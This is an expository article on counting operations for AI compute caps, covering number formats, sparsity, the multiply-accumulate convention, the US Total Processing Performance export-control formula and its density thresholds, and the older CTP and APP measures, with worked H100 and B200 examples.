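# Counting operations across numerical precisions, sparsity and specialized inference chips

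## Why a limit on operations per second needs counting rules

Running an AI system takes a very large amount of arithmetic, mostly additions and multiplications, and engineers rate chips by how many of these operations they can complete in a second. The United States uses a version of this figure in its export controls on chips, and there are proposals to limit how many operations per second a single AI system may use. But a chip can calculate with long numbers or short ones, in more than one notation, and some chips skip multiplications whose result would be zero. One chip can therefore have several correct ratings that differ by a factor of four or more, so a legal limit has to specify which rating applies.

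*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, raises the question most directly. It proposes that governments prevent superintelligence by capping computation in two ways. One cap limits the total computation that goes into a model's output, including its training, to 10^27 operations. The other limits how fast a finished model runs, and starts at 10^20 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Developers would have to report any model that runs above 10^18 FLOP/s.

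In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre calls the capped speed the "Inference Compute Rate" (inference is the use of a trained model, rather than its training). It is "the compute used to produce the next output, divided by the timed interval" between that output and the one before. Aguirre measures it "in FLOP/s or other units" and approximates it, for a model running steadily, as the total speed of the cluster of chips the model runs on. The appendix contains nothing about the length of the numbers or skipped multiplications, and it has no rule for rating a chip. The definition also measures work done, whereas the approximation is closer to a measure of capacity.

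Aguirre acknowledges this gap in a footnote to *Key aspects of how modern general AI systems are made*, in Keep the Future Human. He describes a FLOP as an addition or multiplication "of numbers with some precision" and warns that hardware performance can vary tenfold or more with precision and chip design. He suggests 16-bit operations as the standard, with conversion factors still to be set, and leaves the details to a standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Another footnote gives a rough estimate that OpenAI's o3 model used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle of the ARC-AGI test, which a competent person solves in 10 to 100 seconds. Matching that pace would take about 10^20 FLOP/s, the level of the cap.

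### What counts as an operation

A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights or parameters. To run the network, a chip multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 5 and the weights are 2 and 4. The chip multiplies 3 by 2 and adds the result, 6, to a running total that starts at zero. Then it multiplies 5 by 4 and adds 20, which brings the total to 26. Each of these two steps is a multiply-accumulate (MAC), which by convention counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition.

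Real networks do this with matrices, which are tables of numbers. According to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by one of K rows and N columns produces M × N results, each of which takes K MACs. At two operations per MAC, the total is 2 × M × N × K operations.

The 2 in that formula is only a convention. Chips usually fuse the multiplication and the addition into one instruction, so a manufacturer or a lawyer could count the pair as a single operation. McLellan (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence...and Artificial Performance*, a post for the chip-design company Cadence, noted that a trillion MACs per second can equal 1 or 2 TOPS (trillions of operations per second), depending on the definition. A cap that doesn't specify how to count the pair is uncertain by a factor of two, even before precision is considered.

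### How chips store numbers

Computers store numbers in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 patterns, eight allow 256 and four allow 16. A number format assigns a value to each pattern.

Integer formats use evenly spaced whole numbers. INT8 runs from −128 to 127 (*A Power-Efficient Hardware Implementation of L-Mul*, 2024), and INT4 runs from −8 to 7. Software multiplies these integers by a scale factor to represent the values a network needs.

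Floating-point formats work like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a few bits hold an exponent, and the rest hold the digits, or mantissa. For most patterns the value is

(−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

where S is the sign bit, E and M are the exponent and mantissa bits read as whole numbers, m is the number of mantissa bits, and the bias is a fixed offset that makes negative exponents possible. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer steps within it.

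FP8 comes in two versions because eight bits are too few for both a wide range and fine precision. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3, with four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, for weights and for the values that pass through the network. The largest number in E4M3 is (1 + 6/8) × 2^(15 − 7), or 448. E5M2, which the paper recommends for the gradients that training uses to adjust the weights, reaches 57,344 but in coarser steps. *Golden Ruler* (2026), a catalog of number formats, records that the standard permits two conventions for numbers beyond the range. In E4M3, one turns 1,000 into 448 and the other turns it into an error value.

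The table shows what each format makes of pi (3.14159...), with a scale factor of 1.

| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Largest value | Pi becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 3.140625 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.140625 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 3.25 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 3 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 3 |
| INT8 | whole numbers | 127 | 3 |
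| INT4 | whole numbers | 7 | 3 |

FP4 can represent fifteen distinct values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Its sixteenth bit pattern is a second zero. The format is usable because small groups of numbers share a stored scale factor. In NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, sixteen numbers share one 8-bit factor, which brings storage to 4.5 bits per number, according to NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*. Such formats are already in ordinary use. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models both went through training with many of their weights in 4-bit form.

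Shorter numbers make a chip faster because they need smaller circuits and less data movement. McLellan describes a MAC unit that can do either one 16-bit calculation or two 8-bit ones with the same hardware, so switching to 8 bits doubles the headline TOPS. At 2 bits the headline figure would be eight times the 16-bit one, although McLellan points out that one 16-bit MAC is very different from eight 2-bit MACs. When NVIDIA launched its H100 chip, it stated that FP8 halves the storage and doubles the throughput of the 16-bit formats (NVIDIA, 2022). For Blackwell, the next generation, Huang and colleagues put the maximum rate of 4-bit matrix multiplication at four times the BF16 rate. Doubling the throughput each time the number of bits is halved is a rule of thumb about how designers divide up their circuits, and they can depart from it.

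### Peak rate, achieved rate and the cost of a token

Manufacturers quote peak rates, which assume that every arithmetic unit is always busy. Real programs fall short of the peak by varying amounts. Huang and colleagues cite a program that computes attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to earlier ones, at about 1,200 TFLOPS in FP8 on an H100. That is about 61% of the chip's peak for 8-bit arithmetic. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* reports 76% of peak on Google's TPU v4 chips with a model of more than 500 billion parameters. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, considers a hypothetical 15% and asks whether an operator should be content with it.

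Even "operations performed" is ambiguous, because a chip can execute more operations than a task needs. Chips process matrices in tiles of fixed size. When a matrix is slightly too big to fit a whole number of tiles, some tiles are mostly empty, but the chip still processes them in full. In an example from NVIDIA's guide, a task that needed 0.39% more operations made the chip execute 50% more.

How busy a chip is depends partly on the phase of the work. In the first phase, prefill, a language model processes the whole prompt in parallel. In the second, decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, because each token depends on those before it, as an article in ACM Queue explains. *Lifetime LLM Cost*, by the AI chip designer MatX, estimates that both phases take roughly the same amount of arithmetic per token. But in decode the chip has to load the model's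 weights again for each new token, and unless it serves many requests together, its arithmetic units are often idle while the weights load.

Processing a prompt takes about two operations per parameter per token. Finn explains in *Inference Arithmetic* that each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. A model with 69.35 billion parameters therefore needs 2 × 1,024 × 69.35 billion, or about 142 trillion, operations to process a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

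Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. *MoE-Spec (2026)* notes that the compute needed for inference depends on the active parameters, those the token passes through, rather than the total. The rule becomes two operations per active parameter per token. This approximation is low because attention adds work that grows with the length of the text. Erdil's simplest model treats that work as negligible for short texts, while *What Does a Token Cost?* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2026) counts it.

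This rule can be used to convert the cap into tokens per second. Finn's example model needs about 139 billion operations per token, so 10^20 FLOP/s would allow roughly 720 million tokens per second across all its users. This calculation doesn't depend on bit length. An operator who moves the model from 16 bits to 8 performs the same number of operations per token but needs about half the chips. A cap on operations actually performed would therefore limit a given model's output regardless of format. A cap enforced through the chips' 16-bit ratings would limit the hardware instead, and the operator could double the output by switching to 8 bits. Aguirre's definition suggests a cap on operations performed, but the approximation by cluster speed, combined with the suggested 16-bit standard, comes close to a cap on hardware.

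### The H100 under a cap of 10^20

NVIDIA's H100 product page, which lists a peak rate for each number format, shows how far apart the answers can be. The rates for most of the formats used in AI are marked with an asterisk. According to a footnote in a copy of the datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), these are rates "with sparsity", and the rates without it are half as high. Sparsity here means that the chip skips multiplications by weights that developers have set to zero in a fixed pattern, but the published rate still counts them. The dense rates (those without sparsity) in the table below are therefore half the published ones. The other columns divide 10^20 by each rate, for the SXM version of the chip. TF32 is NVIDIA's own shortened 32-bit format.

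| Format | Dense rate (trillions per second) | H100s under the cap | Sparse rate (trillions per second) | H100s under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 34 | 2,940,000 | none | – |
| FP32 | 67 | 1,490,000 | none | – |
| TF32 | 494.5 | 202,000 | 989 | 101,000 |
| FP16, BF16 | 989.5 | 101,000 | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 50,500 | 3,958 | 25,300 |
| INT8 | 1,979 | 50,500 | 3,958 | 25,300 |

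The top two rows matter little for language models, which rarely run at those precisions. Among the 16-bit and 8-bit formats, the same cap permits between 25,300 and 101,000 chips, with precision and sparsity each accounting for a factor of two. If a MAC counts as one operation, the upper figure rises to 202,000. If the cap applies to operations actually performed, an operator at the 15% utilization Erdil assumes could run about 674,000 H100s in dense FP16 without exceeding it. INT8 operations are not floating-point operations, so a limit in FLOP/s, read literally, would not cover them.

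Defining the limit by a named chip instead of a number of operations per second still leaves some ambiguity, because versions of the same chip run at different speeds. The H100 NVL, listed on the same product page as the SXM version, has a dense 16-bit rate of about 835 TFLOPS, so the cap allows nearly 120,000 of them but only 101,000 of the SXM version. Speeds also differ between circuits within one chip. NVIDIA's launch figures for the H100 in FP16 were about 1,000 TFLOPS on its Tensor Cores, which are built for matrix multiplication, and 120 TFLOPS on its general-purpose units.

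Aguirre's own conversion seems to have this problem. A footnote to the reporting threshold equates 10^18 FLOP/s, "very roughly", with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. That implies 10^15 operations per second for each H100, which fits its dense 16-bit rate, and 10^16 for each B200. The footnote doesn't specify a format, but the most likely explanation is that the B200 figure uses a 4-bit rate. If so, a consistent 16-bit count would put the threshold at about 400 B200s, because the B200 runs 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit.

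### The choices a rule must make

A workable cap must specify whether a multiply-accumulate (MAC) is one operation or two, whether integer operations count, and whether the limit applies to peak capacity or to work performed. It must also weight operations by precision. The US export-control measure, Total Processing Performance, multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of its numbers, so the H100 scores the same at 8 bits as at 16, even though it can perform twice as many operations per second at 8 bits.

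Counting rules also have to say whether skipped multiplications count. McLellan compares two Cadence designs with 512 8-bit MAC units each, both rated at 1 TOPS. One of them skips multiplications by zero, and Cadence says it processes more than 2.5 times as many images per second as the other on a standard image-recognition network. For chips that do not multiply in the usual way, the rules have to define what counts as an operation. Aguirre's cap applies to an AI system, which at this scale runs on tens of thousands of chips, possibly of several kinds and in several buildings, so the rules also have to specify which chips to include in the total.

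## How the US Total Processing Performance formula works

Total Processing Performance (TPP) comes from US export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, keeps a list of goods that may need a license to export, and entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips. An exporter calculates a chip's TPP and compares it with the entry's thresholds to see whether a license requirement applies. The full text of the entry, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), includes technical notes that settle most of the choices about how to count operations.

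### The formula, clause by clause

For each processing unit on a chip,

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

and the chip's TPP is the sum over all its units. MacTOPS is the unit's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates (MACs), in trillions per second. BIS writes a MAC as D = A × B + C, where A and B are the numbers the chip multiplies, C is the running total so far and D is the new total. A chip with 100 identical units, each capable of 1.5 trillion 16-bit MACs per second, would score 2 × 1.5 × 16 = 48 per unit and 4,800 in all.

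The 2 in the formula follows the usual datasheet convention of counting each MAC as two operations, and BIS notes that 2 × MacTOPS "may correspond" to the published TOPS or FLOPS. For most chips, an exporter can therefore multiply the datasheet rate by the bit length. If a manufacturer counts a MAC as one operation, the exporter has to double the published figure first.

Bit length is the length of the longer input to the multiplication, A or B. The lengths of C and D don't affect it. If a chip multiplies 4-bit weights by 16-bit inputs, the bit length is 16.

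The rate must be the theoretical maximum. BIS assumes this is the highest value the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure", presumably a misprint for "a manual or brochure". Anyone with the datasheet can therefore calculate TPP without running a program on the chip or knowing how the buyer plans to use it.

BIS gives one worked example. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800, the main threshold, with 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits or with 300 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits:

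2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800

2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800

The example also shows that integer operations count, with the same weight as floating-point operations of the same length.

Many chips can calculate in several formats and have a different TPP in each. For those chips, the highest value counts. If a chip can process both sparse and dense matrices, the exporter must use the dense rate.

### TPP for the H100 and the B200

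NVIDIA's published rates for the H100 (SXM version), halved where they include sparsity, give these values:

| Format | Dense rate (trillions per second) | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 34 | 64 | 2,176 |
| FP32 | 67 | 32 | 2,144 |
| TF32 | 494.5 | 32 | 15,824 |
| FP16, BF16 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| INT8 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

The H100's TPP is the highest of these values, 15,832, or 3.3 times the main threshold. With the sparse rates it would be 31,664. The TF32 row depends on how one reads "bit length", because a TF32 number takes up 32 bits in memory but multiplication uses only 19 of them. Using 19 bits would lower the row to about 9,400 but would not change the chip's score.

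NVIDIA's B200 adds fast 4-bit arithmetic, with a dense rate of about 10,000 trillion operations per second. Aguirre seems to have used this figure. The chip's 16-bit rate is a quarter of that, so its TPP is 40,000 at either precision (10,000 × 4 or 2,500 × 16). By this measure, one B200 equals about two and a half H100s.

The TPP values match because halving the number of bits doubles these chips' speed and halves the weight the formula gives each operation. More generally, if halving the bits multiplies the speed by k, it multiplies the TPP by k/2.

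When k is more than 2, the shorter format determines the TPP. Suppose NVIDIA redesigned the B200 to run 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and left the 8-bit and 16-bit rates unchanged. TPP would be 60,000 at 4 bits and still 40,000 at 8 and 16 bits, so the chip's official TPP would rise by half, even though a buyer who uses only 8-bit arithmetic would gain nothing. When k is less than 2, the longer format determines the TPP, which stays the same however small the speedup from the shorter format.

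The formula gives a designer who wants to keep a chip below a threshold a reason to limit the speed of its fastest format. A chip that runs 290 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,640. If it runs 4-bit operations exactly four times as fast, its TPP is the same and stays below the 4,800 threshold. If it runs them five times as fast, its TPP rises to 5,800. Weighting operations by bit length therefore affects which chips companies find worthwhile to build, whether or not bit length is the right weight.

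Expressing a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s in TPP would also remove most of the variation in how many H100s it allows. If the cap refers to dense 16-bit operations, the total TPP is 100 million trillion operations per second times 16, or 1.6 billion. That allows about 101,000 H100s whether the operator runs them at 16 or 8 bits, and about 40,000 B200s at 16, 8 or 4 bits. As with any cap on hardware, the operator could still raise output by switching to numbers with fewer bits.

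### The thresholds and performance density

Entry 3A090 sorts chips into two groups, 3A090.a and 3A090.b, and controls 3A090.a chips more strictly. BIS (2023) described the .a chips as the most powerful data-center chips and the .b chips as less powerful ones that a well-resourced buyer could still use to train large AI systems. A chip's group depends on its TPP and its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. For chips designed or marketed for data centers, the thresholds are as follows:

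| TPP | Density below 1.6 | Density 1.6 to 3.2 | Density 3.2 to 5.92 | Density 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | neither | neither | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | neither | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

A value exactly on a threshold belongs to the higher band. One part of the .b definition has no upper limit on TPP, so a chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a density of 4 fits both .a and .b. The overlap makes little difference, because the license exception for .b chips excludes any data-center chip that also meets the .a thresholds.

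The H100 has an area of 814 square millimeters, which gives it a density of about 19, but with a TPP of 15,832 it would be in 3A090.a at any size. For chips with a lower TPP, the classification depends on density. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 is in 3A090.a if its area is no more than about 338 square millimeters, and in 3A090.b if its area is above that but no more than 625. If its area is above 625, it falls under neither.

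BIS added density to stop buyers from getting around the TPP threshold by "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would equal a restricted one. As a result, a larger chip faces a lighter rule than a smaller chip with the same performance. Export Compliance Daily quoted an official who called such purchases "chiplet workarounds". Chiplets are small pieces of silicon that manufacturers combine into larger processors.

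The density test discourages splitting a chip into smaller ones, because splitting leaves density unchanged. If an H100 were divided into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800, but its density would still be about 19, so it would fall in 3A090.a. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 are exempt from both tests however dense they are. If the H100 were divided into ten, each chip would have a TPP of 1,583 and would not need a license under these thresholds. The density test thus forces the buyer to connect ten chips instead of four, which adds cost and slows the work. Another official told reporters that the rule restricts chips that exceed "either of the two parameters", which isn't quite right because of the exemption below 1,600.

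BIS counts only the area of logic dies (the pieces of silicon that calculate, as opposed to memory) made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat on it. *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security’s (BIS) rule* (Kendler, 2022) identified these transistors with the FinFET and GAAFET designs, in a passage about factories working at 16 or 14 nanometers or below. A manufacturer therefore can't lower a chip's density by attaching a cheap die from an older process.

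Unused space on a modern die does count, however. A chip with a TPP of 2,300 and an area of 400 square millimeters has a density of 5.75 and belongs in 3A090.b. If the designer added idle circuits to enlarge it to 720 square millimeters, the density would fall to 3.19 and 3A090.b would no longer cover the chip. The definition doesn't prevent this, but it would be expensive because each chip would use almost twice as much advanced silicon.

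### How TPP replaced the 2022 test

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3A090 in October 2022. The original test had two parts, and a chip needed a license only if it met both. Kendler, then the assistant secretary for export administration, summarized them as 300 TOPS at 16 bits and a connection speed to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second. The speed covered all of a chip's inputs and outputs in both directions except its links to volatile memory, according to ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

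The arithmetic part of the test was already close to TPP. BIS multiplied bits by TOPS and set the limit at 4,800, equivalent to 300 TOPS at 16 bits. NVIDIA's A100, the leading AI chip before the H100, performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 4,992, just above the limit. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

NVIDIA responded with the A800, which kept the A100's arithmetic speed but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so NVIDIA could sell the A800 in China without a license. This made the rule only as strict as the condition that was easier to avoid, and NVIDIA gave up much less by slowing the links than it would have by slowing the arithmetic. The H800 was a similar version of the H100.

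In October 2023 BIS replaced the test because, it said, it had learned that additional chips "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it already controlled. The new thresholds do not include link speed. The A800 has a TPP of 4,992 and falls in 3A090.a on its arithmetic performance alone, as does the H800. In the same document, BIS told a commenter who had asked how to calculate link speed that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry. The adopted text does not contain the parameter, so the reply seems to be left over from an earlier draft.

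One commenter complained that the 2022 rule used the word "operations" without defining it, and that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. The ambiguity could determine whether a chip exceeded the limit. For example, a chip that performs 200 trillion 16-bit MACs per second scores 3,200 if a MAC is one operation and 6,400 if it is two, and the limit lay between those scores. BIS worked on the new technical notes with an advisory committee of industry experts. It considered publishing a practical guide to the old calculation but decided to simplify the text instead.

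In 2023, BIS fixed the method of counting operations, removed the condition that NVIDIA had designed around, and extended the control to smaller chips through performance density. Operations were still weighted by bit length, so a 16-bit operation still counted as 16, and the main threshold stayed at 4,800.

### Chips for other uses

The thresholds below 4,800 apply only to chips that their manufacturers design or market for data centers. Other chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt, whatever their density. BIS wanted to avoid controlling more and more ordinary chips as they improve.

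This makes the sales material part of the test. A graphics card with a TPP of 4,700 and an area of 400 square millimeters has a density of almost 12. It is exempt if the manufacturer designs and sells it for video games, but it belongs in 3A090.a if the manufacturer advertises it for data centers. BIS knew the line was vague and in 2023 asked the public how to define these chips more specifically.

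A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in 3A090.a like any other chip, but its exporter may be able to use a license exception. For exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, the exporter must notify BIS, which has 25 days to decide whether to require a license. Since BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), the notification must include the chip's TPP, its performance density, and a datasheet or other document showing what the manufacturer designed the chip for and how it markets the chip.

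A cap on inference rate could not safely copy this exemption, because a gaming card does the same arithmetic in a data center as in a home computer, and an operator could build a large cluster from exempt cards. The exemption makes more sense in export control, where the government wants to restrict some sales without burdening the trade in consumer electronics.

### Where the figure comes from

TPP relies heavily on manufacturers' claims, so BIS has had to consider cases where those claims are unreliable or missing. The problem is greatest for foundries, which make chips that other companies design. Under BIS's 2025 text, a foundry must presume that any advanced logic chip it exports belongs in 3A090.a and is for data centers. The foundry can overcome the presumption with a datasheet or other statement of TPP and density, but only if it comes from a chip designer that BIS has approved or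 that meets BIS's conditions for authorization.

Otherwise the foundry or an approved packaging company can rely on the transistor count. The presumption no longer applies if the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and the packaging meets conditions on who does it and where. For chips without high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked close to the processor), the limit is higher in later years. The foundry can estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter. BIS warns that this may considerably overstate the true count, but an overestimate is acceptable if it is still below the limit.

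Transistor count is a much cruder measure of computing power than TPP, since two chips with the same number of transistors can differ widely in speed. But a foundry can work out the transistor count for itself, while anyone who doesn't trust the designer's TPP figure has to analyze the design or test the chip.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, amended the chip controls again. The rule appears to leave the TPP formula unchanged, since neither BIS's summary nor the list of changes in the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), mentions a change to it. The rule narrows the ways foundries can overcome the presumption for some designers, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. It also extends TPP from single chips to data centers,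 with a threshold of 12,000,000 for the computing power that one site or a group of linked sites provides to companies from China and other embargoed countries.

### What the formula leaves out

The TPP formula omits the precision of the running total by design, although this precision affects both the cost of a chip and the quality of its results. Between 2,048 and 4,096, for instance, FP16 can represent only even numbers, so adding 0.5 to an FP16 total of 3,000 leaves it at 3,000. A neural network may need thousands of such additions for a single result, so designers often keep the total in 32 bits even when the inputs are much shorter. The longer total needs more circuitry but does not raise TPP. Some chips run faster with a 16-bit total than with a 32-bit one, and because TPP uses the highest rate, it may reflect a mode that users of these chips avoid.

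TPP also doesn't account for the speed a chip achieves in use. A chip has the same TPP whether it runs at 15% or 76% of its peak. This is reasonable for export control, because the government has to decide before the buyer has run anything. For a cap on operations performed, TPP provides only an upper limit. Dividing it by the bit length gives the maximum number of dense operations per second, in trillions, that the chip could perform in that format. A B200 with a TPP of 40,000 can perform at most 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 10,000 trillion at 4 bits. A regulator would need records of the chip's use to find out how many it actually performed.

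TPP also does not measure how fast a chip can load data from memory, which often limits how fast it generates text. In 2026, BIS added a memory-bandwidth limit to part of its licensing policy.

Other gaps look more like oversights. According to ArentFox's summary, the 2022 link-speed test covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the stated speed, but the TPP notes have no such wording. If a manufacturer disables a third of a chip's processing units in software, or sells it with a low clock speed that the owner can raise, its brochure may truthfully give a lower rate than the chip could reach. The phrase "maximum value theoretically possible" suggests that the disabled units count, but the assumption that the brochure contains the maximum suggests that they don't.

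Programmable chips raise a similar problem because their owners decide how to arrange the circuits after buying them. A commenter on the 2022 rule told BIS that such chips have no inherent calculating ability to measure. BIS replied that the rewritten entry addressed this. Entry 3A090 covers programmable chips, but its notes give no method for calculating their peak rate, which depends on the arrangement the owner chooses.

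The definition of density also has a small gap. A chip made entirely with flat transistors has no area that counts, so calculating its density would mean dividing its TPP by zero. This may never matter, since a chip made with such an old process would have trouble reaching a TPP of 1,600.

The instruction is to add up all processing units, but BIS does not specify whether the units must be able to run at the same time. The H100's general-purpose units can also perform MACs, though much more slowly than its Tensor Cores. If they count separately, at 120 trillion 16-bit operations per second, they add 120 × 16 = 1,920, and the H100's TPP rises from 15,832 to 17,752. But the two kinds of unit share power and data connections, and a program may be unable to keep both at their peak.

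One could argue that a combined rate the chip can never reach is not "theoretically possible", and exporters who go by the datasheet will normally use the Tensor Core figure alone. Read literally, however, the formula adds the rates of the matrix and general-purpose units. The H100's export status is the same either way, because both totals are far above 4,800. But a chip with a TPP of 4,500 from its matrix units and 400 from its general-purpose units reaches the main threshold only if the two are added. Under a cap with a total TPP of 1.6 billion, an operator could run about 101,000 H100s if only the Tensor Cores count, and about 90,000 if both kinds of unit do.

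## Other definitions: older computer controls, AI laws and research units

Before TPP, the US already had a measure that weighted operations by the length of their numbers. By 2006 the government had rated computers for export control by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), for more than a decade. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) then replaced CTP for computers with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more.

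### Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP)

The 2006 rule reprints the CTP method because some controls on microprocessors still depended on it. An exporter first worked out the rate at which an arithmetic unit completed operations on numbers of a given length, and then multiplied that rate by a word-length factor:

L = 1/3 + WL / 96

WL is the number of bits. A 64-bit operation has a weight of 1/3 + 64/96, or 1. Shorter operations have lower weights, but the constant 1/3 keeps every weight above a third. TPP's weight is proportional to bit length, so it can approach zero. The table compares the two measures for a chip that doubles its speed each time the numbers halve in length, with its 64-bit weight and score set to 1.

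| Bits | CTP weight | CTP score | TPP weight | TPP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 3.33 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 6 | 0.0625 | 1 |

As with TPP, the exporter used the word length that gave the highest score. On modern AI chips, that would be the shortest one. An H100 would score 1.67 times as high at 8 bits as at 16, and a B200 three times as high at 4 bits as at 16.

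By 2006, cheap PC chips had exposed the problem. They had gained multimedia instructions (MMX), which split a 64-bit register into several short numbers and process them together. Handling four 16-bit numbers instead of one 64-bit number quadruples a chip's rate and halves the weight of each operation, so its CTP doubles, but it doesn't run a physics simulation any faster. BIS concluded that counting short-word operations overstated the scientific capability of such systems "by as much as a factor of two". It mainly wanted to control vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and CTP didn't separate them clearly enough from clusters of off-the-shelf processors.

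CTP specified some details that TPP leaves open. If a machine's units could not all run at once, the exporter counted the fastest combination that could. To find it, the exporter drew up a sequence of instructions, beginning with the slowest unit, and noted which units were busy in each cycle. A similar note in the TPP formula would settle whether an H100's general-purpose units count alongside its Tensor Cores. CTP also excluded "extraordinarily short execution times" for operations on particular numbers, such as multiplication by 0 or 1, so a shortcut for zeros did not raise a computer's rating. The dense-rate rule in TPP has a similar effect.

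MACs were treated more oddly. A unit that completed an addition and a multiplication in the same cycle counted as two units, and where units shared memory, each one after the first counted for only 75%. Read literally, these rules give one such unit 1.75 operations per cycle, compared with 2 under TPP.

### Adjusted Peak Performance (APP)

The replacement is much shorter. For a computer with n processors,

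APP = W1 × R1 + W2 × R2 + ... + Wn × Rn

R is a processor's peak rate of floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions per second. An addition and a multiplication in the same cycle count as two operations. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraFLOPS (WT). The notes to the formula require the "maximum value theoretically possible" and rely on what the manufacturer claims "in a manual or brochure". BIS evidently reused this language for TPP, which confirms that "annual or brochure" in the TPP text is a misprint.

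The two weights allow for the gap between peak and achieved speed. BIS chose them after studying applications and results on High Performance Linpack, a benchmark that times a computer solving a large system of equations. BIS called the 0.3 a "rough approximation" of how non-vector machines performed relative to vector ones. Every non-vector processor gets the same 0.3, however efficient it is.

APP does not count the 16-bit operations of NVIDIA's A100, though the chip's peak rate for them is sixteen times its 64-bit rate. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025), a technical description of a university machine, lists the A100's peak rates as 19.5 trillion operations per second at 64 bits and 311.9 trillion at 16 bits (FP16). The chip's APP is 0.3 × 19.5, or 5.85 WT, if it counts as a non-vector processor, and 0.9 × 19.5, or 17.55 WT, if it counts as a vector processor.

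Under the notes, a processor that cannot calculate with 64-bit numbers has a rate of zero, and so an APP of zero. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) lists FP16, BF16 and INT8 as the formats of Huawei's Ascend 910, one of the main Chinese AI chips. A chip with only those formats has an APP of zero however fast it is, so a cap on APP would not limit how many of them an operator could run.

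This choice was reasonable in 2006 because BIS was concerned with weapons design and similar research, and judged 64-bit arithmetic the most meaningful measure of a supercomputer for that purpose. BIS had also considered counting processors, or adding memory and interconnect bandwidth to the formula, but these alternatives were hard to define or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did.

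The change also altered the relative sizes of the old limits. For several of them, BIS found a chip at the CTP threshold, calculated its APP and rounded up. A limit of 28,000 MTOPS became 0.002 WT, while one of 6,500 MTOPS became 0.0015 WT. The first had been more than four times the second and was now only a third higher. CTP could not be converted to APP at a fixed rate, because chips with the same CTP could differ widely in 64-bit speed. A government that changed the counting rule for an inference cap would face the same difficulty, because any new number would allow some operators more computation than before and others less.

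US regulations for computers still use APP. The main control level was 0.75 WT in 2006, which a non-vector computer reaches at 2.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) includes a limit of 70 WT for computer technology.

### Training thresholds in AI laws

AI laws have mostly counted operations for a different purpose, to identify powerful models by the total arithmetic used to train them. A developer can reach the same total with many chips in a month or a few chips over years. None of the laws below caps how fast a finished model runs, but anyone drafting such a cap would probably start from the definitions in these laws.

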